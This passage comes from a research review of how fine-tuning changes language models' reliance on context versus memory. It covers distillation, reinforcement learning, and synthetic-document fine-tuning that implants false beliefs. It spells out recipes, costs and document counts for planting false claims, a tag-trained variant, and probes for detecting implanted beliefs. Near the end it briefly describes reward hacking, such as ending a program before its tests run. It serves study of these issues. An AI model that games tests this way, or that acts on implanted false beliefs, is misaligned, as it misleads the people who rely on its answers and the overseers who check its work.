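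There were exceptions. The base model got 0% without worked examples, which the researchers attributed to its never having learned to follow instructions. The switch also worked poorly in a base model they had fine-tuned separately on the task, perhaps because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model where they found the direction. It worked best when the model could copy its answer from the context, so it may work less well when a clinician's question requires reasoning from a guideline.

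### A defect or sensible scepticism?

Even if fine-tuning only turns down a model's use of context, researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. Goyal and colleagues call the drop detrimental and treat it as a failure of instruction tuning. Pandere and colleagues consider it reasonable for a model to reject an unsupported claim that contradicts what it knows.

Scepticism doesn't explain some of what Goyal and colleagues saw. When a user asks for a different ending to a famous quotation and the model gives the usual one, there was no false claim for it to doubt. Context reliance also fell even when the prompt told Llama 2 to answer only from the context, an instruction that a merely cautious model should have followed. The models that Wang and colleagues tested missed hidden sentences that contradicted nothing, which caution doesn't easily explain either.

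The main evidence for scepticism is that the models resisted short claims but not passages. If tuning had made them ignore context in general, they should have resisted both. But the passages also differed from the short prompts in repetition and format, and results from Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these differences could explain some of the contrast.

There is also a gap in the evidence for scepticism. Pandere and colleagues write that their instruct models reject false context more, and that this doesn't mean they ignore true context. But every short statement in their test was false. A sceptical model and one that distrusts all short statements would get the same score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher also tested short statements reporting real changes:

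| Model | Follows real updates | Follows false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 70% |
| Instruct model that has become sceptical | 75% | 25% |
| Instruct model that has become less responsive | 30% | 25% |

Pandere and colleagues measured only the right-hand column. Measuring the left-hand column too would show whether tuning had improved the model's judgement or only made it less responsive to context. This would require carefully matched statements, because a model's training data can't show whether a later change is real. The model can still assess whether the change is plausible and whether the source is good. A sceptical model should accept "The CDC now recommends 500 mg" more readily than an unsourced claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

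Passages about invented subjects would make a useful control. The model has no stored answer about a person who doesn't exist, so any drop in how often it follows such a passage after fine-tuning would be a loss of reading ability. It would also help to check whether the model mentions the discrepancy when its answer contradicts the passage. A careful reader who doubted a new dose would point this out, but a model that returns the old dose without comment gives the clinic no chance to notice.

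Finally, running these tests at regular points during tuning would show whether the changes happen together. Goyal and colleagues followed models through training but didn't test whether the models could tell a sound update from a false claim, and Pandere and colleagues examined the heads only in finished models. Until someone combines the two approaches, the evidence for a defect is stronger in the older models that Goyal and colleagues trained. Scepticism remains a plausible but untested explanation for how the newer models behave.

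## Does the kind of training signal matter?

Most of the fine-tuning experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning, while the published instruct models had gone through several kinds of training in sequence. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated the signals more cleanly by training the same small model in three ways on the same questions about scientific papers. They then checked whether its answers changed when the paper changed. All three methods made the model more accurate but less responsive to the document, and on-policy distillation had the largest effect on both.

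### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation uses text that the teacher model wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the corrections:

1. The student receives a question and a document, and writes its own response.
2. At each token of that response, the teacher reads the same question and document, plus what the student has written so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token.
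3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The student therefore learns from the kind of text it produces itself, including its mistakes. The usual measure of the gap between the two models is the reverse KL divergence. At each position, it is

gap = the sum over all tokens of p × log(p / r)

where p is the student's probability for a token and r is the teacher's. Xu and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model as the student and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher.

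### Changing one fact in a paper

The main test used QASPER, a collection of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing. For each test question, Xu and colleagues made a second version of the paper that supported a different answer. They edited the one fact that decided the answer, for example by changing a drop of 4.2 points to 0.4, and updated any other sentence that depended on it. They left the question and the rest of the paper unchanged. This avoids the leftover clues that weaken entity substitution.

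These pairs of papers give the rate of evidence bypass:

bypass rate = correct answers kept after the change / correct answers before the change

Out of 1,000 questions, the base model would answer 490 correctly from the original papers and repeat about 98 of those answers after the edit, a bypass rate of 20%. The distilled model would answer 524 correctly and repeat about 188, or 36%. The two rates don't cover exactly the same questions, since each is based on that model's own correct answers, but the number of repeated answers also nearly doubled.

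A model can stop giving the old answer without finding the new one, so the table lists accuracy on the altered paper in a separate column. The last column shows how often each model correctly declined to answer after the researchers deleted the evidence.

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, altered paper | Bypass | Declined, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
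| SFT on answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% |

A developer who saw only the first column of results would choose distillation. The distilled model kept nearly all of its accuracy gain when the researchers reworded the key passage without changing its meaning, so it wasn't simply confused by edited text. Its reasoning also had less support in the papers, with the share of relevant claims backed up by the cited text falling from 69.8% to 57.0%.

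Distillation had the same effect on a second set of questions, taken from peer reviews, and on a 1.7-billion-parameter student. In these three tests, accuracy rose by 2.1 to 2.9 points on the original papers and fell by 2.6 to 4.5 points on the altered ones.

### Is it the kind of signal or the amount?

The training runs used the same questions and the same number of updates and training tokens. They were more closely matched than in most studies, but still differed in intensity in some ways. To equalise the tokens, Xu and colleagues repeated the short answers and left out some of the longer reasoning. Distillation also gives the student the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, whereas SFT gives it only one correct token.

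The methods that raised accuracy more also raised bypass more. Accuracy rose by 1.2, 2.4 and 3.4 points under the three methods, and bypass rose by 3.6, 9.5 and 15.7 points, respectively. So distillation may have caused more bypass partly because it taught the model more. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because bypass rose by 3 points for each point of accuracy gained under answer-only SFT and by 4.6 points under distillation.

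Stronger evidence that the signal itself matters comes from a variation in which Xu and colleagues pointed out the critical passage to the teacher, while the student still received only the question and the paper. The student's accuracy rose to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the altered ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%, below the base model's rate. Giving the teacher only the labels of the relevant paragraphs had a smaller effect, with bypass at 22.8%. Distillation can therefore make a model both more accurate and more responsive to evidence. An unaided teacher may sometimes miss the passage or answer from memory, and the student would learn to do the same.

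This variation requires someone to mark the critical passage for every training question. QASPER includes these annotations, but a clinic distilling a large medical model into a cheaper one would itself have to find the critical passage in each guideline.

### Stronger beliefs, more bypass

Before training, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student preferred the original answer when it had no document. They then divided the questions into four equal groups by the strength of that preference.

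| Prior preference for the original answer | Base model's bypass | After distillation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 12% | 17% | 5 points |
| Second quarter | 16% | 24% | 8 points |
| Third quarter | 21% | 34% | 13 points |
| Strongest quarter | 29% | 49% | 20 points |

The increase is larger for stronger beliefs even in relative terms, at 42% in the weakest quarter and 69% in the strongest. Distillation seems to have made the student rely more on answers it already favoured, since a general decline in reading ability wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But this is a correlation, and questions with familiar answers may differ from the others in other ways.

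Part of the problem is that when every question comes with only one document, a model can memorize the answer to each question and ignore the document without making more training errors than a model that uses it. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose score for the original answer, relative to its rival, is u + v, where u comes from the model's existing preference and v from the document. If the document supports the rival answer instead, the score becomes u − v.

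Suppose one model has u = 0 and v = 3, and another has u = 2 and v = 1. Both scores add up to 3, so both models give the right answer a 95% probability in training. After the document changes, the first gives the old answer a 5% probability and the second gives it 73%. Their training loss is identical, so training on it doesn't favour the model that follows the document. Similarly, a model can fit Goyal and colleagues' examples with a redundant context by relying on either the context or its memory.

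SFT has this problem too, so the problem can't explain why distillation raised bypass more. The reverse KL divergence may be part of the reason, because it weights each token by the student's probability. If the teacher divides its probability evenly between two answers and the student puts 99% on one, the penalty is 0.64. Forward KL, which weights tokens by the teacher's probability, gives a penalty of 1.61 and so pushes harder to raise the student's probability for the other answer. Switching to forward KL lowered bypass from 35.8% to 28.8%, and to 24.5% when Xu and colleagues also flattened the probabilities. But accuracy on the original papers fell to 50.7% and 48.9% respectively, which erased much or all of the benefit of distillation.

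### Preference training and reinforcement learning

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* compares SFT with preference training and reinforcement learning, neither of which Xu and colleagues tested. Its nine training recipes all started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Before this training, the model gave the context's answer in 55.8% of decided cases on a set of altered facts. Preference training added 9.2 points on average, and SFT on conflicts added 6.3. The two reinforcement learning recipes that the researchers repeated added 0.6 and 1.7 points, which could be chance.

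Preference training helped far more on questions like those in its training data. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 38 points on those questions but only 9 on the other test, so a clinic shouldn't expect the larger gain on its own documents.

Reinforcement learning did improve what it rewarded. The model's score on ordinary questions with supporting documents rose from 44.2 to 56.3. Only one of the five reinforcement learning recipes rewarded the context's answer in conflicts, and it gained just 0.8 points in a single run. All five used GRPO, an algorithm in which the model makes several attempts at each problem:

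advantage of an attempt = its reward − the group's average reward

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happened on 61% of the training questions. A short round of SFT made the context's answer appear in more groups, but the share of uninformative groups hardly changed, and further reinforcement learning added only 0.1 points.

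These recipes differed in their data and length as well as their objective, so the ranking doesn't show that preference training is inherently better at making models rely on context. The effect also depends on what the preferred answers look like. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute Llama 3.1 8B's stronger tendency to favor passages worded like the question to its preference data. In that data, the preferred responses were more similar to the question than the rejected ones were, by a margin about four times as large as in the 1B model's data. Reinforcement learning afterwards mostly kept the direction set by preference training.

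### When a longer run reverses the effect

The amount of reinforcement learning can decide whether it makes a model stubborn or responsive. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, showed this with small transformers trained from scratch on text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. In 5% of games the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

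0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching the probabilities. After reinforcement learning, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. Training made them rely on their prior knowledge more when the evidence was weak and less when it was strong.

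This worked only if the models already tried the hammer often enough. When the pretraining games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. The key still won most games, so training kept rewarding its use and cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half.

A model can learn to switch from a group of attempts only if at least one of them switches and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated how many such groups each run could be expected to contain, and found that a run with about 35 had an even chance of learning to switch. With four or eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. In these experiments, a short run made the models less responsive, but a longer run of the same training usually made them more responsive. Goyal and colleagues saw the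 opposite in instruction tuning, where responsiveness declined late in training.

The largest of these models had only 85 million parameters, and their evidence came from their own failed attempts rather than a document. The threshold of 35 groups applies to this game and training recipe. But reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the model never gives, which may also explain the weak results with Qwen2.5.

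The reward can also favour either the context or the model's stored knowledge. The Trustworthy-Alignment method rewards answers based on counterfactual documents, whereas *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains a model to fall back on correct stored knowledge when the context is misleading.

The order of training also matters. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two types of conflict, those between documents and those between documents and the model's memory. The model did better on whichever type came last in training. It scored 77.3 on memory conflicts when they came last and 69.2 when they came first. On conflicts between documents, it scored 79.7 when they came last and 70.8 when they came first. These scores measure overlap with a target answer, so they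 show skill at resolving conflicts and not simply a preference for context.

### Easier recall and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also make stored facts easier for a model to recall, which might make the model more likely to rely on them when a document contradicts them. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0% to 10.1% on facts the model previously couldn't state, while SFT on the same data reached only 0.96%. The training examples didn't include these facts, so the gain came from better access to existing knowledge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning produced lasting improvements in recall in three model families, while SFT overfitted and preference training changed little.

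The first of these works attributes the gain to repeated training on the model's own attempts, which on-policy distillation also involves. Distillation may therefore have increased bypass partly by making stored answers easier to access. But both works measured recall without a conflicting document, so this link is untested.

Models trained to reason at length don't always resist their context. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that these models handled most kinds of conflict better than ordinary instruct models did, although in some cases the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more accuracy than the non-thinking version. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reported that reasoning models sometimes override unusual instructions and fall back on familiar patterns. Comparisons between finished models like these can't isolate the effect of reasoning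 training.

Tests across training stages give another mixed result. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how well models recall information given in the prompt. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT cut failures from 194 to 58 out of 400, and later preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed that count. In a related model, however, recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. A classifier reading the model's internal vectors showed no clear loss of the information, which suggests the model may have retained it without using it.

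None of these studies compares SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning and distillation on the same knowledge conflicts while controlling for how much each method changes the model. Xu and colleagues come closest, but they cover only SFT and distillation and don't control for this. The evidence suggests that the training signal matters, but it isn't enough to support a general ranking of the four methods.

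### Learning which fact to recall

Some fine-tuning makes a model use its context more without making it trust the context over its memory. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that reads "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," and should continue with "Greece". The model has to infer from the examples that each landmark is followed by its country, then recall the Parthenon's country from its weights.

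One experiment used a two-layer transformer trained on 256 invented subjects, each with eight types of attribute. After pretraining, the model could recall an attribute when the surrounding words indicated which type was wanted, but it almost always failed when given only a list of examples. Fine-tuning on lists that covered half the subjects taught it to answer correctly for the other half too.

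The model couldn't have learned the other subjects' attributes from fine-tuning, so it must have learned a new way to retrieve facts it already had. In a simpler one-layer version, Vasudeva and colleagues showed that the part linking subjects to their attributes can stay unchanged. Fine-tuning needs to change only where the model attends and how it maps the examples to a type of attribute. Their proof assumes that fine-tuning covers every possible attribute value, which is easier than covering every subject because many landmarks share a country.

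Like Huang and Lee's analysis, this concerns context and memory working together. It doesn't test whether the model would accept a prompt that placed the Parthenon in Spain.

### Long contexts and weaker stored knowledge

Long training documents may reduce how much knowledge a model stores. Uzunoglu and colleagues pretrained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, varying only the context window, which is how much text the model can see at once. Models of the same size received the same number of training updates. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions with no supporting text rose as the window grew to about 2,048 tokens, then fell as it grew towards 32,768.

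They think a model has less need to store something that earlier pages already reveal. They also proved that a longer window can never increase the minimum information the weights must hold to reach a given accuracy, because a model can always ignore the extra text. The proof shows that a model could store less, but it doesn't establish that training will make it do so. In a control with equally long sequences but no useful distant text, both the improvement and the decline disappeared, which supports their explanation.

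Weaker stored knowledge may not be the only cause. The test questions were short, so they were less like the training conditions of models trained with long windows, and Uzunoglu and colleagues found signs that the best window depends on the length of the test. General language understanding, which depends on more than remembered facts, also declined when training windows exceeded about 2,048 tokens.

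Their fine-tuning experiments give more direct evidence that the choice of which weights to update affects how much a model relies on its context rather than its training, even when the training examples are the same. When they trained Qwen3 models on relevant documents but updated only the MLPs, the models did better without documents and were less easily misled by wrong ones. Updating only the attention weights made the models benefit more from correct documents, but wrong ones also hurt them more.

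Distillation can also move context into the weights deliberately. The teacher sees a system prompt or a hint, and the student learns to give similar answers without it. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that giving the student the original text often made its answers worse, even on questions it had answered correctly without that text. A clinic that distilled a guideline into its chatbot and then pasted the same guideline into the prompt could therefore get worse answers, although the chatbot's training and prompt agreed.

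## How firmly does a model hold a belief that fine-tuning put there?

In most of the experiments so far, the model learned its answers in pretraining, so researchers couldn't tell how much text had taught it each one. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) gives them more control. They pick a claim, usually a false one, train a model on thousands of generated documents that treat it as true, and then try to get the model to abandon it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually keep plausible false claims despite warnings, argument and long reasoning, but often abandon them after reading a detailed account of the truth.

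### How researchers implant a claim

Slocum and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted 24 claims into four levels of plausibility, partly by whether the events fell before or after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training text ends).

| Grade | Claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square | Basic world knowledge |
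| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 | News reports in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data |

The claims about events after the cutoff are the weakest test of overriding a belief, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. The original model already tended to agree with these claims, since the real events were surprising.

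To implant a claim, Slocum and colleagues adapted a recipe that Anthropic researchers had published earlier in 2025:

1. They started from a "universe context", several paragraphs that describe a world in which the claim is true, with supporting background and consequences.
2. A language model used this description to plan, write and revise 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages.
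3. They put a short marker at the start of each document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA to predict the text of both sets, as in pretraining.

The marker and the web pages help stop the model from raising the claim everywhere. Without them, a model trained on a false claim about a drug for ALS (a fatal nerve disease) might bring up the drug in advice about careers in health policy. The synthetic documents for one claim totaled about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model.

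Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two other ways of changing what a model asserts, prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes an MLP layer so that a subject leads to a new answer, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for baking a cake.

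A model can repeat a claim without treating it as true, so the researchers measured what they call belief depth. It has three parts:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the claim in related tasks.
- **Robustness:** whether the claim survives scrutiny and challenge.
- **Internal representation:** whether the model's internal vectors for the claim resemble those for facts it learned in pretraining.

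### Using the claim in related tasks

To test how generally a model applied a belief, Slocum and colleagues asked questions that depended on a claim without stating it. For the false claim about the temperature for baking cakes, they asked a model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long the ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

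SDF models used their implanted claims in all three kinds of task, though they used the egregious ones less reliably. One model had learned that traders unconsciously favour prices matching Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, it recommended them and cited the invented research as a reason. Models also used the implanted claims when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

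Prompted models did about as well on these tasks, so using a claim widely doesn't show that the model holds it firmly. Weight editing mostly failed. It often changed one detail of a story and left the rest unchanged, partly because the method needs short statements with a clear subject and answer.

Whether a trained belief affects related tasks may also depend on the subject. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' answers to direct questions shifted, but their behaviour on practical tasks and loosely related questions didn't. These documents were meant to change opinions on contested subjects, whereas a baking temperature is a value that a model can use directly when writing code for an oven.

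### Warnings, criticism and debate

The simplest challenge was a system prompt saying that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. This lowered belief only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones. For example, one false claim was that Kansas voters had passed an abortion amendment, which 59% of them actually rejected. After the warning, the prompted model returned to the true result, while the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

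But the warning doesn't identify the false belief, and a model may have no good way to find it. When Slocum and colleagues asked the models what false information they had recently learned, the models could rarely name it. Asking whether they had any surprising beliefs worked much better, because the synthetic documents often described the claim as surprising.

In a second challenge, the researchers showed the model an answer that agreed with the implanted claim, said the answer came from a model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with it. The Kansas model questioned whether courts were still blocking an abortion ban mentioned in the answer, then repeated that the amendment had passed. SDF models usually missed the falsehood unless the claim was egregious. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false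 when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

In the debate test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns. The SDF models mostly kept their position and often defended it with details from their training documents, while prompted models often gave way. Some of Claude's arguments were weak. In the published Kansas debate, it kept asking how such a narrow win could have had such immediate legal effects, but a narrow win can easily have them, so the model had little reason to change its answer. Slocum and colleagues also pointed out real facts that conflicted with a claim, and the models tended to reply vaguely that the two could be reconciled.

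### More time to reason

Longer reasoning might let a model discover the contradiction for itself. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, on six claims from the three grades that contradict its training. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways:

- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps;
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis;
- telling it to think for anything from five seconds to a working day;
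- forcing it to use a fixed number of tokens.

None of these consistently reduced belief. In one case, the model wrote that recipes commonly recommend baking cakes at 350°F but still answered 450°F. The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the truth on egregious claims and to the falsehood on plausible ones.

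The tests stopped at 1,200 tokens, which is short by current standards, because the model began to repeat itself after that point. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training doesn't reward a model for questioning what it already believes. A model trained to question its beliefs might give up more of these claims.

### Contradictory evidence found during a task

Belief in the implanted claims was much less resistant to documents. Slocum and colleagues wrote the start of a response in which the model had already run a web search that returned the full true account, then had the model finish the response. Belief in the implanted claim fell substantially.

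Slocum and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, giving the original model a search result that supported the false claim. For most kinds of claim, the original model adopted the falsehood about as often as the SDF model returned to the truth. They conclude that models are generally sensitive to authoritative text in their context. The comparison suggests that the implanted beliefs were about as firm as the genuine ones, at least against this kind of evidence.

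The source of the evidence mattered too. The same account changed the model's answers least when it was in the system prompt, more when it came from a user, and most when it was a search result. A user's account had more effect when the user presented it with greater confidence and authority. Even in the system prompt, the account changed the model's answers far more than a warning did, so a clinic might do better to give its chatbot the full guideline than to tell it to doubt itself.

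This fits the earlier findings about counterfactual contexts, where models followed coherent passages more readily than bare contradictions. The search result gave the model a complete alternative to its story, while the debate only raised objections.

### Why implausible claims are brittle

The model kept believing subtle claims and false news events through most of the challenges, but not when it was given the full contradictory accounts. It often affirmed egregious claims when asked directly, but not when it had to examine them. This was clearest when the model saw the true and false accounts side by side and had to say which was more likely. Neither SDF nor prompting produced much belief in the egregious claims on this test.

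A claim's plausibility to the original model was a good predictor of how well SDF would work. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by giving the original model questions with one true and one false option and recording the probability it assigned to the false one. On most tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in belief after training across the 24 claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

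A likely reason is that an egregious claim conflicts with much of the model's earlier training. A false referendum result contradicts little besides reports of that referendum, but an inverse-cube law of gravity contradicts material on planetary orbits, physics exercises and a great deal of engineering, and training on documents about the law can't override all of it. The model can answer a direct question using what it learned from the new documents, but a request for criticism may lead it to draw on what it learned earlier.

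Drawing attention to an egregious claim can also weaken a model's belief in it. When Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models a system prompt that supported the implanted claim, belief in plausible claims rose slightly, but belief in egregious ones fell significantly.

### How many documents a belief needs

Some of the most direct evidence on how the amount of fine-tuning affects a belief comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents per claim. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, the models gave the false answer to most direct questions about subtle claims and events before the cutoff. More documents still increased belief in egregious claims and belief as measured by the side-by-side test. Most of these results appear in charts without exact values.

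Using more documents can add both more varied text and more training steps. To separate these effects, the researchers kept the number of steps fixed and repeated a smaller set of documents. For the more plausible claims, far fewer documents worked just as well, so the number of steps seems to matter more than fresh text. For egregious claims, repeating documents worked much less well than using new ones. One such claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make code reviewers skip sections. Belief in it was 80% after one pass over 40,000 documents, but 50% after 20 passes over 2,000 documents, which is the same amount of training.

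Even a small LoRA update to the weights can implant a false belief, given enough training. After one pass through the training data, rank-1 matrices implanted claims much less successfully than the usual rank-64 ones, but after ten passes the rank-1 matrices produced strong belief.

Models used a claim more widely when the training documents were more varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on related tasks.

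The consistency of the documents also mattered. The researchers began with documents that were vague, partly contradicted the universe context and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making them consistent and more direct raised belief considerably, while making them realistic did much less. Citing famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Replacing technical with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

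Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study, also readily adopted the false claims, though the researchers had to train it on synthetic conversations instead of documents. The trend may not extend to the best current models, which are far more capable.

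### Training a model to believe whatever a tag states

SDF needs a new training run for every claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to replace these runs with a single one by training a model to treat any statement inside a "facts" tag in its prompt as something it already knew. Their method, which they call prompt-conditioned SDF, in effect trains a model to rely on one part of its context.

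They generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 subject areas and wrote documents that assumed each one was true. They then trained the model on examples with a claim in the tag followed by a document about it, and the model learned to predict only the document. Some of these claims were true, so that the tag wouldn't simply signal a falsehood. Other examples paired ordinary questions with an empty tag, no tag or an irrelevant claim, and trained the model to answer as it had before.

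At test time, the tag contained claims the model had never seen in training. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt in its answer or its reasoning. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after training on 10,000.

These runs used 100 documents per claim and a single pass, so more claims also meant more training. Based on the researchers' settings, training grew from about 2,500 steps with 100 claims to about 250,000 with 10,000 claims. A smaller experiment suggests that extra steps alone don't explain the rise. With 40 claims, increasing the documents per claim from 10 to 500 raised belief only from 21% to 32%. Training on many different claims probably teaches the model a general rule about the tag.

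The 86% figure also depends on the claims and the model. The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On false claims from two public datasets, belief was about 16% after training on 100 claims and 60% after 4,000. After training on 1,000 or more claims, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the tagged claims, but it had mostly learned to follow the tag openly and acted without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

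Beliefs from the tag were also less likely to survive challenges than beliefs from ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model about a claim, asked whether it was sure, and then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. The tag-trained model kept the claim after both challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model with the same tag in its prompt. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using claims without citing the prompt raised the rate to 55%, but models trained on a single claim still kept their claim more often.

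Tag training was the weaker method, but it did less than training on a single false claim to make models accept other invented things. When asked whether made-up minerals, rivers and companies were real, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, compared with 11.6% for the tag-trained model and 34.3% for models with one implanted claim. All of them still recognised real things as real.

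### Belief or learned behaviour?

A model could keep defending a claim because it treats the claim as true, or because training gave it a habit of asserting it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked. The gravity model fits this description because it used the false law in one kind of task and rejected it in another.

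Slocum and colleagues found good evidence that the SDF models were not just pretending to believe false claims. They told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true. It answered direct questions much as an SDF model did, but dropped the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, it also dropped subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff far more often than the SDF models did.

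They then tried to train models to only pretend the false claims were true. Labelling every document as false had little effect on belief, except for egregious claims. The models could recognise these documents as false when asked, but still learned the claims from them. By contrast, when the researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt listed the false claims and told it to pretend they were true, the model no longer held the claims once they removed that prompt.

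This shows that the same false statements can produce either a lasting belief or a temporary performance. But the performance depended on a prompt the researchers could remove. If a model learned to play a role in every conversation, these tests might not reveal it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this concern and notes that checking an implanted belief is much the same problem as checking any other belief a model seems to have.

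Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true from false statements using the model's internal vectors. They trained it on general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. It classified most of them as true and the correct alternatives as false, except for the most egregious claims. But it gave similar results for prompted models, which often abandoned the claims when challenged, so a "true" reading from this probe doesn't show that a belief is firm.

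A stricter probe did distinguish between the methods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained the model. They tested the probe on each of the 60 subjects after training it on the other 59. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it could not distinguish eight SDF claims from genuine knowledge: all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. These eight were the most plausible claims.

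Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that training on a narrow subject leaves marks in a model's internal vectors that reveal what the subject was. The strict probe may have picked up marks like these. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe relied partly on features for falsehoods and hypothetical situations, which might indicate doubt, and partly on how ordinary a statement sounded. The synthetic documents used many words for surprise, so the signal from how ordinary a statement sounded could reflect only their style.

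Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief more directly. They used a "Jacobian lens", which maps a model's internal vectors to the words they would tend to produce, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong". At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. The tag-trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so it showed almost no sign of treating false claims differently from true ones.

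The training may have suppressed this signal without creating belief. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. The count predicted which claims the tag-trained model would defend against objections only after reinforcement learning, and Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that reinforcement learning could have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt.

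Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested implanted beliefs differently, by checking whether they shaped what a model learned next. Their experiment concerned reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to reward hack can start to behave badly in other ways too. Earlier researchers had prevented this wider misbehavior by stating in the training prompts that reward hacking was acceptable.

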